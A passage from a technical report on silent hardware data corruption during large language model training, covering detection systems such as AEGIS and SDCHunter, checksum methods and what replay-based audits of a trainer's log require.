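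Meta plans to expand Prometheus to about a million GPUs. If a single job used them all and Llama 3's rate still applied, Meta would detect an SDC incident about every three and a half hours. This figure is only an illustration, since the Llama 3 rate comes from six incidents on an older type of GPU. At the current average of one interruption of any kind per 54,000 GPU-hours, the same job would be interrupted about every three minutes.

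### Repeated steps in an honest log

A complete log of a large training run contains discarded work, so a log that showed every step exactly once would be suspicious. Google reports that about 4.5 percent of the steps it computed for Gemini 2.5 were replays or rollbacks for debugging the model. Llama 3's training stopped 466 times in 54 days, and after a stop a trainer usually has to repeat the steps since the last checkpoint.

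Suppose a log contains two attempts at step 5,312. Both start from the same state, but their results differ, and step 5,313 continues from the second. A verifier that replays step 5,312 on healthy hardware should obtain the second result. The first does not match, but no later checkpoint depends on it, so the error did not affect the model. If the verifier treated every unmatched result as a violation, it would penalize the trainer for finding and correcting a fault.

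Commitments complicate recovery when the trainer finds a fault late. The search could take many hours with Google's older method, and by then a trainer might already have sent the verifier hashes of several corrupted checkpoints. The trainer cannot withdraw those hashes, but it can add an entry stating that training returned to an earlier checkpoint and continued from there, and then commit to the new checkpoints. The verifier would check the new checkpoints as the final model's history and keep the hashes of the abandoned ones on file.

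The abandoned steps still need checking, because a dishonest trainer could hide other work by reporting it as rollbacks without giving details. In a run of 21.2 million GPU-hours, 4.5 percent is about 950,000 GPU-hours, enough to train a smaller model. The log therefore needs commitments and data records for discarded attempts too, so that the verifier can replay a sample of them. The replay will not match an attempt that a chip corrupted, but it should match one that the trainer abandoned for another reason, such as a poor choice of settings.

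Each attempt also needs a record of which chips took part. When some TPUs failed during the Gemini 2.5 run, Google continued training on the rest at around 97 percent of normal speed until the failed group recovered. Hardware failures interrupted that run several times an hour, so the set of working chips changed often. ServerNews reports that when a failure hits one copy of the model on Prometheus, the other copies repeat the step and continue training. Because results can depend on the number of processors, a verifier who replays such a step with the full set of chips may get a mismatch even though no chip made an error.

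## ByteDance's 35 million GPU-hours of checking during training

Meta and Google looked for silent faults when a job stopped or a training metric jumped. ByteDance checked the arithmetic while its models trained, even when nothing looked wrong. Lei and colleagues presented ByteDance's system, AEGIS, at the OSDI conference in July 2026.

AEGIS runs quick checks on each GPU during training to flag computations that may have gone wrong. Some of these checks use an algebraic property of matrix multiplication, and others compare values that training already computes twice. A slower second stage then confirms or dismisses each suspected error before AEGIS reports a fault.

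### A checksum for matrix products

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in training a language model. Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham published a cheap way to check it in 1984. Let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by $\mathbf{1}$ adds up each of its rows, and for any two matrices that can be multiplied,

$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1}).$$

The left side adds up the rows of the finished product. The right side arrives at the same sums without using the product at all. Take, for example,

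$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 100 \\ 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 1001 & 1005 \\ 102 & 110 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of $AB$ add up to 2006 and 212. The rows of $B$ add up to 200 and 6, and multiplying $A$ by these two sums gives

$$10 \cdot 200 + 1 \cdot 6 = 2006, \qquad 1 \cdot 200 + 2 \cdot 6 = 212.$$

If a faulty circuit returned 1007 instead of 1005, the first row of the product would add up to 2008 instead of 2006. The difference would reveal an error somewhere in that row.

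The check needs far less arithmetic than the multiplication. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiply-add pairs, while the check takes about 50 million operations, less than 0.1 percent as many. The check takes longer than its arithmetic alone would because the GPU also has to move the data.

The check can miss two errors in the same row if they cancel out. It also cannot detect a number in $A$ or $B$ that was wrong before the multiplication, because both sides of the equation use it.

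### Why rounding hides the error

Training usually stores numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits, compared with 24 in the 32-bit format float32. Between 512 and 1,024, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 4, so it stores 1001 as 1000, 1005 as 1004, and the wrong value 1007 as 1008. The table shows what happens to the first row of the example, whose expected sum is 2006.

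| Values used for the check | First row | Row sum | Gap from 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16, healthy GPU | 1000, 1004 | 2004 | 2 |
| bfloat16, faulty GPU | 1000, 1008 | 2008 | 2 |
| float32, healthy GPU | 1001, 1005 | 2006 | 0 |
| float32, faulty GPU | 1001, 1007 | 2008 | 2 |

With bfloat16, the healthy and faulty products are equally far from the expected sum, so no threshold can separate them, whereas with float32 only the faulty product differs from the expected sum.

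AEGIS can use the more precise values because modern accelerators already produce them. They multiply bfloat16 inputs but add up the results in float32 accumulators, and they round to bfloat16 only when they store the finished product. AEGIS adds up the rows before this rounding. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) presents the same idea and estimates that checking before the rounding makes detection about 1,000 times finer.

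Lei and colleagues measured the difference by injecting errors into real training operations. They expressed the size of each error as a multiple of the operation's typical float32 gap during normal training. When the errors were the same size as that gap, the float32 checksum caught 98 percent of them and the bfloat16 checksum caught none. The bfloat16 checksum matched that rate only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger, and it never located a fault in production.

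Float32 also rounds, so real matrices always leave a small gap and AEGIS still needs a threshold. It bases the threshold on recent gaps, which change slowly during training. If a gap exceeds the threshold, AEGIS raises the threshold, for instance by doubling it, and lowers it again after a quiet period. This keeps a burst of harmless rounding differences from producing more suspicions than the second stage can check.

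Attention, the operation that combines information from different parts of a text, has a checksum of its own. The forward pass computes weighted averages of a set of vectors $V$, using a matrix of weights $P$ in which each row adds up to 1. The backward pass computes the gradient for $V$ as

$$dV = P^{\top} dO,$$

where $dO$ is the gradient for attention's output. Since each row of weights adds up to 1, this step only redistributes the gradient and leaves its total unchanged. Suppose the rows of $P$ are (0.25, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.5) and the output gradients are 4 and 8. The gradients for $V$ are then 5 and 7, and both pairs add up to 12. A different total points to an error in this step or in the calculation of $P$, so one cheap comparison covers several matrix products.

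### Values that training computes twice

The backward pass needs many intermediate values from the forward pass. Storing them all would take too much memory, so trainers often discard some and compute them again later. If training is deterministic, the recomputed values should match the originals in every bit. AEGIS condenses each set of values into a short fingerprint by combining all its numbers with exclusive or, then compares the fingerprints.

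This comparison needs no allowance for rounding. It also covers operations that the matrix checksum does not, such as normalization, which rescales the values passing through the network. AEGIS fingerprints only the last result in a chain of recomputed operations, because an error earlier in the chain normally changes everything after it.

This kind of fingerprint can miss an error if the same bit flips in two numbers. For example, 1010 ⊕ 0110 and 1011 ⊕ 0111 both give 1100, even though the last bit of each number has changed. *TrainSDC* adds a second fingerprint that also mixes in each number's position, so the flips are less likely to cancel out.

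When a checksum gap looks suspicious, AEGIS saves data for a recheck. For most matrix products, it saves only the row of $A$ with the largest gap and the matching row of the product. The weights in $B$ are normally still in memory, so AEGIS doesn't need to save them. The GPU later computes that row of the product again and compares it with the saved result bit by bit. If they differ, AEGIS reports a fault.

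These repeats take little time away from training. Under pipeline parallelism, a GPU is often idle while it waits for data from another group of layers, and AEGIS schedules the repeats in those gaps. It also reserves a short slot at the end of each training step for any that remain.

Like Google's repeated steps, these comparisons can miss a GPU that makes the same error both times. All the faulty GPUs that AEGIS found gave the correct result some of the time, but AEGIS was poorly suited to finding GPUs that never did.

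### Eighteen incidents on thirteen GPUs

Over 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS identified 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. That gives

$$\frac{35 \text{ million GPU-hours}}{18} \approx 1.9 \text{ million GPU-hours per incident.}$$

At this rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs, about the size of ByteDance's large runs, would have one incident every eight days. Under the same assumptions as for Llama 3, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from one incident per 1.2 million GPU-hours to one per 3.3 million. Here too, repeated incidents on the same GPU make the real uncertainty larger.

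Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure, such as a NaN loss, so an operator who relied on such failures would have missed the other 15.

The figures do not support the conclusion that Meta's six Llama 3 incidents were also a sixth of the true number. ByteDance had three visible failures, or one per 11.7 million GPU-hours, while Llama 3 stopped for a suspected silent fault once per 3.5 million. ByteDance does not name its GPU model, and the two companies may have screened their hardware differently or attributed failures by different rules.

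Comparing repeated values revealed 12 of the incidents, and checksums and the warnings based on them revealed the other six. The total is a minimum because AEGIS ran the checksums on only a sample of operations. In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, running checksums on every eligible operation slowed training by 1.6 percent on average, and a version that also covered the weight gradients slowed it by 2.4 percent. Sampling reduced the slowdown in production to 0.86 percent.

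If that slowdown applied to the whole deployment, the checks used about 300,000 GPU-hours, or 17,000 for each incident found. On a 10,000-GPU job, that is less than two hours of training per incident. Continuing from a corrupted checkpoint and then having to go back could easily waste more time than that.

The incidents were not evenly spread over the deployment:

| Part of the deployment | Incidents | GPU-hours per incident |
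|---|---|---|
| First half | 13 | 1.3 million |
| Second half | 5 | 3.5 million |
| Whole | 18 | 1.9 million |

Lei and colleagues attribute the decline to the removal of faulty GPUs. This is plausible, because the same devices would otherwise have kept causing errors, but the numbers are small. If the rate were constant, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. An auditor should still expect a newly assembled cluster to have more faults than one that has been checked continuously for months.

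These incidents also can't be counted as failed replay segments. One incident may involve many wrong values, and after AEGIS confirms a fault, the trainer can remove the GPU and return to an earlier checkpoint. The corrupted steps then belong to an abandoned attempt. If a replay of the final model's history fails, a fault that AEGIS missed is a more likely cause than one it caught.

### Wrong elements in a regular pattern

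Lei and colleagues compared a 768 × 2,048 matrix product from one faulty GPU with the correct result and mapped the wrong elements. The errors appeared only at positions that repeated at regular intervals in both directions. Most of them came in runs of four neighboring elements.

The pattern suggested that one part of the chip was at fault. A GPU contains many execution units that work in parallel, each computing its own blocks of a large matrix. The researchers inserted an instruction that reported which unit had computed each wrong element, and it was consistently unit 94.

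Each execution unit in this GPU has a matrix core, which multiplies small blocks of numbers in one instruction, and a vector core for other arithmetic. Given the same inputs, unit 94 made errors with its matrix core but not with its vector core. The defect was therefore in the matrix core or the circuits that serve it.

Simulations support the link between a lasting fault and a regular pattern. Tung and colleagues simulated a data-center GPU down to its logic gates and fixed individual signals at 0 or 1. Faults in the matrix circuits corrupted memory addresses in a pattern that repeated every 16 positions. Some faults in the ordinary arithmetic circuits produced a pattern that repeated every four. The researchers suggest that these patterns arise because a GPU groups its data and threads, so many outputs pass through the same circuit.

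The intervals depend on the chip, the number format and how the software divides the matrix, so there is no universal pattern to look for. Such a map also requires the individual elements of the faulty product. A checkpoint contains only the weights after many such products have contributed to them, which makes the original pattern much harder to recover.

### One flipped bit in memory

Another GPU had a fault in its main memory. During the forward pass, it stored a float32 number that the backward pass needed. When the GPU read the number back, only one bit had changed, from 0 to 1. The value computed in the backward pass then differed from the original, and the fingerprints no longer matched.

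Error-correcting code (ECC) should repair this kind of error, but it reported no error. Lei and colleagues suspect that the ECC itself failed. ECC would also have missed a bit that flipped on its way to memory, before the hardware calculated the check bits. In either case, the comparison of repeated values caught an error that ECC missed.

A memory fault can also disappear for a while. A diagnostic tool flagged one GPU for faulty memory, but the GPU passed every offline test after a reboot. A month later, AEGIS again detected silent corruption on it, and the tool reported the same memory fault. On other faulty GPUs, the time between errors during training ranged from seconds to days.

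A clean test result is therefore weak evidence against a suspected trainer who blames a hardware fault. Technicians often reboot a machine before they examine it, and the reboot may remove the symptom that would have supported the trainer's explanation. If a faulty GPU passes the test and the trainer returns it to service, it may corrupt the same job again.

### What the checks missed

Lei and colleagues ran a training task ten times on each of eight machines that had previously produced silent errors. AEGIS detected faults on all eight, while the GPU vendor's diagnostics, which take hours to run thoroughly, detected faults on only two.

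The choice of machines favors AEGIS in this comparison. All eight had passed strict tests before they entered service, so offline testing had already failed on them. If AEGIS had originally found most of them, it was also likely to succeed on them again. An earlier ByteDance study put the diagnostics' success rate at about 70 percent. No single method within AEGIS found all eight faults either, and three machines triggered only one of its four detectors.

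The researchers repeated a matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on one faulty GPU and saw three kinds of wrong result: a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, and infinity. When they scaled the inputs up or down, the errors appeared only within certain ranges of values, which is why standard tests can miss such faults. Meta's faulty core similarly failed only for certain powers.

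AEGIS missed at least one faulty GPU during the deployment, which corrupted a computation outside the network's main layers, where AEGIS had no checks. ByteDance looked for other missed faults by investigating crashes and invalid values, and by periodically repeating whole training tasks to compare their losses. The losses agreed, but as with Meituan's repeated steps, comparing losses is a weaker test than comparing all the weights.

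AEGIS also issues warnings that it cannot confirm by a repeat. It does so when the checksum gap on one GPU is vastly larger than on GPUs performing the same operation for other copies of the model, for example a million times the level that 90 percent of them stay below. There were 21 such warnings:

| Warnings | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 11 | GPUs with reproducible faults |
| 6 | One suspicious GPU, over a month; offline tests could not reproduce a fault |
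| 3 | Different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are common |
| 1 | None given |

The six warnings from a single GPU probably indicate a defect, since it is hard to see why rounding would keep triggering warnings on the same device for a month. A trainer in a dispute might have no better evidence.

One alarm came from software. The training framework read invalid input data, which caused a routine to write outside its assigned memory. The overwritten values made the repeated computation differ from the original, just as a hardware fault would.

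ByteDance found no silent faults in the communication between GPUs. Lei and colleagues suggest that the links are safer because they have several layers of error detection, whereas the arithmetic circuits have few.

### Newer work on checksums

Other evidence about checksums is less favorable. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested real faulty servers from Amazon's cloud. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) reports that that study's float32 checksum failed to flag 14 of 15 servers, apparently because the errors were small enough to pass as rounding.

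The Amazon test's results may differ from ByteDance's partly because of the threshold. The Amazon test used a theoretical limit for rounding errors, while AEGIS learns its threshold from the gaps it observes. Gao and colleagues note that theoretical limits can be 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than the actual errors, so a fault could cause an error far larger than normal rounding and still go undetected. Even at ByteDance, though, checksums and their warnings accounted for only a third of incidents.

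Khosla ran his own experiment to test whether a better threshold could make the checksum work after the product has been rounded to bfloat16. He measured about 80 million row gaps on a healthy GPU and set the threshold so that about one correct multiplication in a million would trigger an alarm. He then flipped bits in finished products. The check caught 304 of 400 single flips in the exponent, which sets a number's scale. That is 76 percent, below the 90 percent target he had set in advance. The check caught none of the 600 products with flips in the lowest bits of the fraction.

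Khosla tested artificial faults on one older type of GPU, so these shares do not predict performance on defective chips. The low-bit result still matters for replay, because an error too small for a checksum to detect can change a weight. A trainer could therefore check every matrix product this way, get no alarm, and still fail an exact replay.

*Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, September 2026) addresses two practical problems. AEGIS needs access to the float32 accumulators inside the multiplication routine, but many of these routines come from chip vendors and cannot be modified. FP-Sketch has an unmodified routine return its result in float32, checks that result, and only then rounds it to 16 bits.

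FP-Sketch can also locate several errors in one product. The usual method compares a plain sum of the entries with a sum in which each entry is multiplied by its column number. If the entry in column 3 is too high by 8, the plain sum is off by 8 and the weighted sum by 24. Dividing 24 by 8 gives the column. But if the entries in columns 1 and 3 are both too high by 8, the sums are off by 16 and 32, and the division gives column 2, where there is no error.

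To avoid this, FP-Sketch distributes the entries over many random groups, so two errors rarely fall into the same one. It recomputes each suspected entry before reporting it. In a test with two injected faults per product, it located all 80 faults, while the ordinary checksum located two.

How well FP-Sketch works depends on the size of the errors it is set to detect. When the researchers injected faults partway through a multiplication, some changed the result by only 2 to 9 percent of a typical entry. FP-Sketch was set for larger errors and located 55 percent of the faults with bfloat16 inputs. After the researchers adjusted it, it found 78 of 80 faults in a new set.

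The check is also slow. On an NVIDIA H100, it took 25 to 225 percent as long as the multiplication itself, depending on the shape of the matrices, and it has to run every time. AEGIS slowed training by at most 2.6 percent in ByteDance's tests. The first figure is for single multiplications and the second is for whole training steps, so they aren't directly comparable, but FP-Sketch is clearly not yet a low-overhead replacement.

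The main advantage of FP-Sketch is diagnostic, since a record of where errors occur could help an operator find the faulty part of a chip. Napolean and colleagues acknowledge that recomputing a corrupted product is faster than locating and repairing its errors. FP-Sketch also recomputes suspected entries on the same GPU, so a lasting fault can go undetected if it corrupts the original and the repeat in the same way.

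## ByteDance's 23 defective GPUs and replay as a way to find them

AEGIS checks arithmetic throughout a training run. SDCHunter, another ByteDance system, starts only after a run has crashed or its loss has become abnormal, then replays the last stretch of training to find the GPU responsible. Zheng and colleagues described it in July 2026, along with a study of 23 defective GPUs from the company's clusters. SDCHunter reruns training from a checkpoint, as a verifier would, but its operators doubt only the hardware, not the trainer's honesty.

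### Ten runs from one checkpoint

When the loss of one ByteDance model spiked, engineers repeatedly restarted training from the same checkpoint on the same cluster until they had ten runs. Run 2 spiked much as run 1 had, but runs 3 and 4 did not spike, which made the engineers suspect the hardware. The spikes returned in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, at completely different steps. The engineers stopped the training, took the affected machines out of service and traced the spikes to silent corruption.

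Runs 3 and 4 may also have contained errors. In a separate test on defective GPUs, Zheng and colleagues recorded the intermediate results of training as well as the loss, and the intermediate results were wrong well before the loss changed.

Zheng and colleagues took the moving spikes as a sign of faulty hardware, because an error in the code would typically cause a spike at the same point each time. This is a reasonable first guess, but some software bugs also cause spikes that move.

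### A software bug with the same symptoms

The race condition that ByteDance's experts spent five days on was one of these. Zhou and colleagues traced it to a kernel, a routine that runs on the GPU, in the model's embedding. The embedding is a table with one row of weights for each token, or word fragment, that the model reads. The kernel adds up the gradients for each row during the backward pass, and the race condition made some of these sums slightly wrong. The optimizer wrote the error into the table, and the next forward pass read it.

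The faulty run's loss matched a correct run's exactly up to step 3,080, then differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081. When engineers reran the job, the symptoms appeared at other steps and in other layers, and in a later training run the same bug surfaced around step 1,535. The engineers searched the forward pass, where the symptoms were, but the error came from the backward pass before it. The faulty kernel had been part of PyTorch, a widely used training framework, for seven years.

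Engineers using Zhou and colleagues' tool, OpGuard, found the bug in about 15 minutes. OpGuard computes a short fingerprint of the data entering and leaving each operation in two runs, then reports the first operation where the fingerprints differ.

Engineers can tell a race condition from a hardware fault by moving the work to other GPUs, because a race condition can occur on any GPU but a hardware fault stays with one device. Repeating the work on the same GPUs doesn't distinguish them.

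A hardware fault can also look like a software bug. Zhou and colleagues describe a crash that took engineers 14 days to explain. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. A GPU flipped one bit in the record of these assignments, so a token went to the wrong subnetwork. Training continued for about 30 more operations, then stopped because two arrays had incompatible sizes. Nothing in the error message suggested a hardware fault. With OpGuard, the diagnosis took half an hour, most of it spent on stress tests to confirm the hardware fault.

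### When the faults appeared

Of the 23 GPUs, 13 were found because they disrupted training. The other ten failed offline tests that used real training workloads. Zheng and colleagues do not give the number of GPUs in the fleet, so we cannot tell from their study how common defective GPUs are.

| When ByteDance first detected the fault | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Burn-in tests before deployment | 25% |
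| First two months of use | 25% |
| Within six months | 10% |
| Around one year | 40% |

Alibaba, by contrast, caught about 90 percent of its faulty CPUs before they did any production work. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GPUs wear out. The GPU vendor's analysis suggests that heavy computation gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. Once a GPU had begun to make errors, its error rate typically rose.

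The table shows when ByteDance noticed each fault, which may have been long after the fault began. According to the same study, standard tests miss more than 60 percent of defective GPUs, so some of the faults found after a year could have been there from the start. The sample is also small, since 40 percent of 23 GPUs is only about nine.

### Kernels, number formats and input values

Zheng and colleagues recorded the kernel in which each GPU's first error appeared. Their percentages correspond to four GPUs with first errors in matrix multiplication, four in a mixture-of-experts routine and three in attention. The other 12 GPUs were split evenly among six other kinds of kernel, including one that normalizes values and one that computes averages. The usual stress test repeatedly multiplies large matrices, so it might never run the kernel that fails.

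The researchers then used several number formats to test the four GPUs that had matrix multiplication faults. TF32 in the table is a shortened version of the 32-bit format.

| GPU | 32-bit | 64-bit | bfloat16 and float16 | TF32 and 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| B | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| C | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| D | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |

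All four multiplied correctly in bfloat16, the usual training format, so a test in bfloat16 alone would have missed all of them. Zheng and colleagues suggest that circuits for 32-bit and 64-bit numbers fail more often because they are larger and more complex. Four devices are too few to establish this, and the GPU that Lei and colleagues examined showed the opposite pattern, with errors in its matrix core but not in its vector core.

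Errors also depended on the input values. On three defective GPUs, the researchers repeated 32-bit matrix products with input values of different magnitudes. Two of the GPUs made errors at every magnitude, but the third failed only within certain ranges, and its errors were smaller than 0.001. Later operations can absorb an error that small, so it may never show in the loss.

Zheng and colleagues found no difference between defective and healthy GPUs in exception reports, performance counters or status registers, and no anomalies in clock speed or temperature. As with ECC counts, normal monitoring readings are therefore no evidence that the arithmetic was right. These results are consistent with Alibaba's finding that some CPUs fail more often when hot, because an ordinary operating temperature can still be warm enough to trigger a chip's fault.

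### Occurrence rates

Zheng and colleagues measured each defective GPU's occurrence rate by replaying the workload that had triggered the alarm. The rates ranged from 100 percent down to 0.000001 percent, or one replay in 100 million.

At the low end, a replay probably means a short excerpt of the workload, because the researchers narrow the workload down to a single kernel that fails reproducibly. It can hardly mean a whole training step, since 100 million one-second steps would take more than three years. An auditor should therefore not read these rates as the chance of an error per training step.

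The study also estimates the cost of finding a defective GPU by the older method of repeated software replays. Here $p$ is the rate at which the fault visibly changes the loss:

$$\text{debugging cost} \approx \frac{0.029\%}{p} \text{ of the computing power for the full training run.}$$

The search takes almost no computing power if the fault shows every time, but it would take 2.9 times as much as training the model did if the fault shows only 0.01 percent of the time. By the time such a rare fault became visible, it would also have affected ten or more checkpoints. In a run under audit, the trainer would probably have committed to all of them.

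### How SDCHunter finds the faulty GPU

SDCHunter first loads the latest checkpoint, then divides the parallel copies of the model into two halves, which Zheng and colleagues call replicas. Both replicas process the same batches, so each copy should produce the same numbers as its partner in the other replica.

Comparing every number would take far too long. SDCHunter instead hashes only the data that GPUs pass from one pipeline stage to the next. Suppose one copy and its partner produce the hashes in the first two columns:

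| Output of | Replica 1 | Replica 2 | Replica 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 7e | 7e | 7e |
| Stage 2 | b4 | 09 | b4 |
| Stage 3 | c1 | 5a | c1 |

The two replicas' hashes match for stage 1 but not for stage 2, so the error arose in stage 2. Comparing two replicas doesn't show which one made the error, so SDCHunter runs a third on spare machines that engineers believe are healthy. In this example, the third replica's hashes match those of replica 1, so the fault is in replica 2.

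The operator removes the machines that ran the faulty copy and resumes training from the last verified checkpoint. The operator replays fewer than 100 steps in this part of the diagnosis, and the job is running again within an hour.

SDCHunter then looks for the individual GPU while the main job continues without it. It replays the faulty step on the suspect machines and on a healthy group, this time hashing the intermediate results layer by layer. The first result that differs between the two groups identifies the kernel that produced it, and the training software can map that kernel to the GPU that ran it. This search adds less than an hour.

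Finally, engineers confirm the diagnosis with the vendor's hardware tests. If the GPU passes, they repeatedly replay the original workload on it until they can reproduce the error in a single kernel.

The method assumes that at least one replica is healthy. If all were corrupted in the same way, their hashes would match even though the result was wrong. Zheng and colleagues consider this very unlikely because defective GPUs are rare and fail independently. For such cases they fall back on vendor diagnostics and machines they already know to be good. An auditor and a trainer whose results disagree are like the first two replicas, and they would need a third machine that both trust.

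SDCHunter compares replicas with each other and not with the original run, so it finds nothing unless the fault recurs during the replay. An audit can detect an error without a recurrence, because the trainer's record preserves the wrong result and a single replay on healthy hardware will produce a different one. Explaining the error does require the fault to recur, which may take a great many replays if the fault is rare.

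### Coverage and overhead

By the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper, SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs. The researchers compared it with other methods on GPUs with confirmed faults and on errors they injected into training.

| Method | Defective GPUs detected | Injected errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware Sentinel, Meta's exception-based tool | 17.5% | Not tested |
| GPU-Burn, a common stress test | 20% | Not tested |
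| Monitoring the loss or gradient size | 25% | 16–17% |
| Vendor diagnostics | 30% | Not tested |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% |

The 100 percent figure is partly circular because it covers only GPUs with confirmed faults, many or all of which SDCHunter itself had found. The 91 percent figure is more informative because the researchers injected the errors and knew where each one was, although injected errors may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. SDCHunter detected the injected errors after three steps on average, whereas they took 127 steps to show up in the loss.

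The low figure for vendor diagnostics may understate how many defective GPUs they can catch. Lei and colleagues found a similar share, two machines out of eight, but operators run these diagnostics before training and remove the machines that fail, so the defective GPUs that remain are mostly ones the diagnostics cannot catch. A version of OpGuard that runs alongside training found 21 defective machines at ByteDance, all of which had passed the vendor's checks. Some may be among SDCHunter's 40, since both tools run in the same company's clusters.

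SDCHunter's hashing adds less than 4 percent to the training time. Hashing every intermediate result made training about four times slower in one test.

### Cluster size

Replaying a job on tens of thousands of GPUs at full size is expensive, so an auditor would prefer to use a smaller cluster. But when Zheng and colleagues compared 64 and 128 GPUs, the change of scale affected the loss more than a faulty GPU did, so they could not have told from the loss alone which of the two had caused a difference.

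SDCHunter avoids this by changing only the number of model copies. Each copy is still divided into the same pipeline stages and tensor slices, and it uses the same kernels and order of communication. The two replicas can then match each other exactly, but they may not match the original run, because gradients from fewer copies may add up in a different order. A verifier has to match the trainer's record, so it can use this shortcut only if the training software adds gradients in an order that does not depend on the number of copies.

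Zhou and colleagues also found a way to compare runs with different degrees of tensor parallelism. Every GPU does the full computation instead of its share, which keeps the order of additions the same but gives up the main benefit of dividing the work. The method would not help with a record from an ordinary run, in which each GPU computed only its share.

A replay on fewer machines may also leave out the defective device. In one case, a failure appeared in a job on 1,024 machines but not in a replay on 512, because the faulty machine was not among the 512. This helps an auditor checking the record, who should replay on healthy hardware, but a trainer trying to show that a chip caused the mismatch has to include the original machines.

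### Network layout

Two runs on clusters of the same size can also differ if their networks are different. A broken network card or a drop in bandwidth can make NCCL, NVIDIA's GPU communication library, add up gradients in a different order. Zheng and colleagues ran the same training on five network layouts, and the losses drifted apart although nothing was wrong with the GPUs. In a similar case at ByteDance, engineers took three days to find that the network layout had caused a mismatch.

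ByteDance now fixes the method and the number of channels that NCCL uses. It also records the order of communication during training, and SDCHunter repeats that order in the replay. A verifier would also need this information, so the trainer's record has to include it along with the code, data and random seeds.

### Detailed logging

Engineers could find the exact kernel that failed by recording a checksum after every kernel, but this added 684 percent to the running time in Zheng and colleagues' tests. Checksums for each layer added 37 percent, and checksums only where GPUs communicate added 4.3 percent.

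Heavy logging also changed the faults. It lowered the error rate on two defective GPUs, probably by altering the timing of operations on the chip. New errors appeared too, including NaN values that the original run had not produced. Tracing can also hide software bugs. When Zhou and colleagues used a tracing tool that forced the GPUs to synchronize, four of their 20 bugs no longer appeared.

This mostly affects the trainer's side of a dispute. On a healthy GPU with deterministic settings, extra logging should leave the results unchanged, so a verifier can record as much detail as time allows. But a trainer who reruns a segment on the suspect GPU with the same detailed logging may see no error, even though the GPU corrupted the original run. It is safer to start with a rerun as close to the original as possible.

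### The cost of deterministic training

Replay depends on deterministic training, which reduced debugging time at ByteDance by 70 percent. Zheng and colleagues found that it changed step time by less than 0.01 percent, but this figure comes from one operator, which used its own models and kernels that its engineers had partly rewritten for the purpose.

Published figures for attention are much less favorable. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic backward pass of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, has up to 37.9 percent lower throughput than the ordinary version. It is slower because many parts of the GPU contribute to the same gradient and have to wait to add their contributions in a fixed order. *FoldAttention* (2026) gives almost the same figure for FlashAttention-3 and up to 25 percent for FlashAttention-4.

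These figures apply to one operation and not to a whole training step. At 37.9 percent lower throughput, the backward pass of attention takes

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.379} \approx 1.61$$

times as long. If it normally accounted for 10 percent of a step, the whole step would take about 6 percent longer. That is still hundreds of times ByteDance's figure, so ByteDance must use a faster deterministic version or train models in which this operation matters much less. Better scheduling can recover some of the loss. The method in *DASH* made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times faster on NVIDIA H800 GPUs.

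Researchers within ByteDance seem to differ on whether determinism is practical. Zhou and colleagues say that determinism across the full software and hardware stack takes too many resources for production, if it is feasible at all. But their goal is broader than that of Zheng and colleagues, and includes controlling the timing of parallel operations and getting identical results from different generations of GPU. The settings Zhou and colleagues recommend, which they describe as lightweight, are largely the ones that Zheng and colleagues use.

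ByteDance keeps these settings on during both the original training and the replay. A verifier cannot add them to the original run afterwards. If the trainer left them off to save time, even the trainer may be unable to reproduce the recorded checkpoints exactly, and the verifier has to accept results within a tolerance.

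## What a faulty chip does to the model: Amazon's unhealthy nodes and injected errors

When a replay fails, the verifier can measure the difference between its two versions of the checkpoint. If hardware faults changed models in a typical way or by a typical amount, the verifier might be able to tell from the difference whether a fault caused it. Researchers have studied these changes by training models on defective machines and by injecting errors into training on healthy GPUs.

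### Fifteen defective servers

Ma and colleagues from Harvard and Amazon studied 15 nodes (servers with several AI accelerators each) that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. Some had been healthy at first and began to fail after use in training.

The researchers paired each faulty node with a healthy one and ran the same training separately on each at the same time. The training was deterministic, so any difference between the two runs came from the faulty node.

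One error affects everything after it, so simply comparing the two runs would soon mix new errors with the consequences of old ones. To separate the two, Ma and colleagues regularly overwrote the faulty node's values with correct ones from its healthy partner.

| Level of the test | What the healthy node corrected | How often |
|---|---|---|
| One submodule | Its outputs and gradients | After every submodule |
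| One optimizer step | The model's weights | After every step |
| A training period | Nothing | Never |

A submodule here is either a layer's attention operation or its feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

In the submodule test, 12 of the 15 nodes made errors, at very different rates. On Node 11, an average of 2.9 percent of the numbers attention produced in the forward pass were wrong. Node 15 made no errors in the forward pass and got about seven numbers in a quadrillion wrong in the backward pass of the feed-forward network. The errors often came in bursts separated by long stretches of correct results.

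The size of the errors varied just as much. The average error among Node 15's wrong values stayed below 2 percent, while on Node 9 it peaked at almost ten trillion times the correct value. Such ratios can exaggerate the harm, because even a modest error is enormous relative to a correct value close to zero.

For a single optimizer step, the researchers trained a model the size of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 and compared the gradients:

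$$\text{worst-case noise} = \max_j \frac{\|g'_j - g_j\|_2}{\|g_j\|_2}$$

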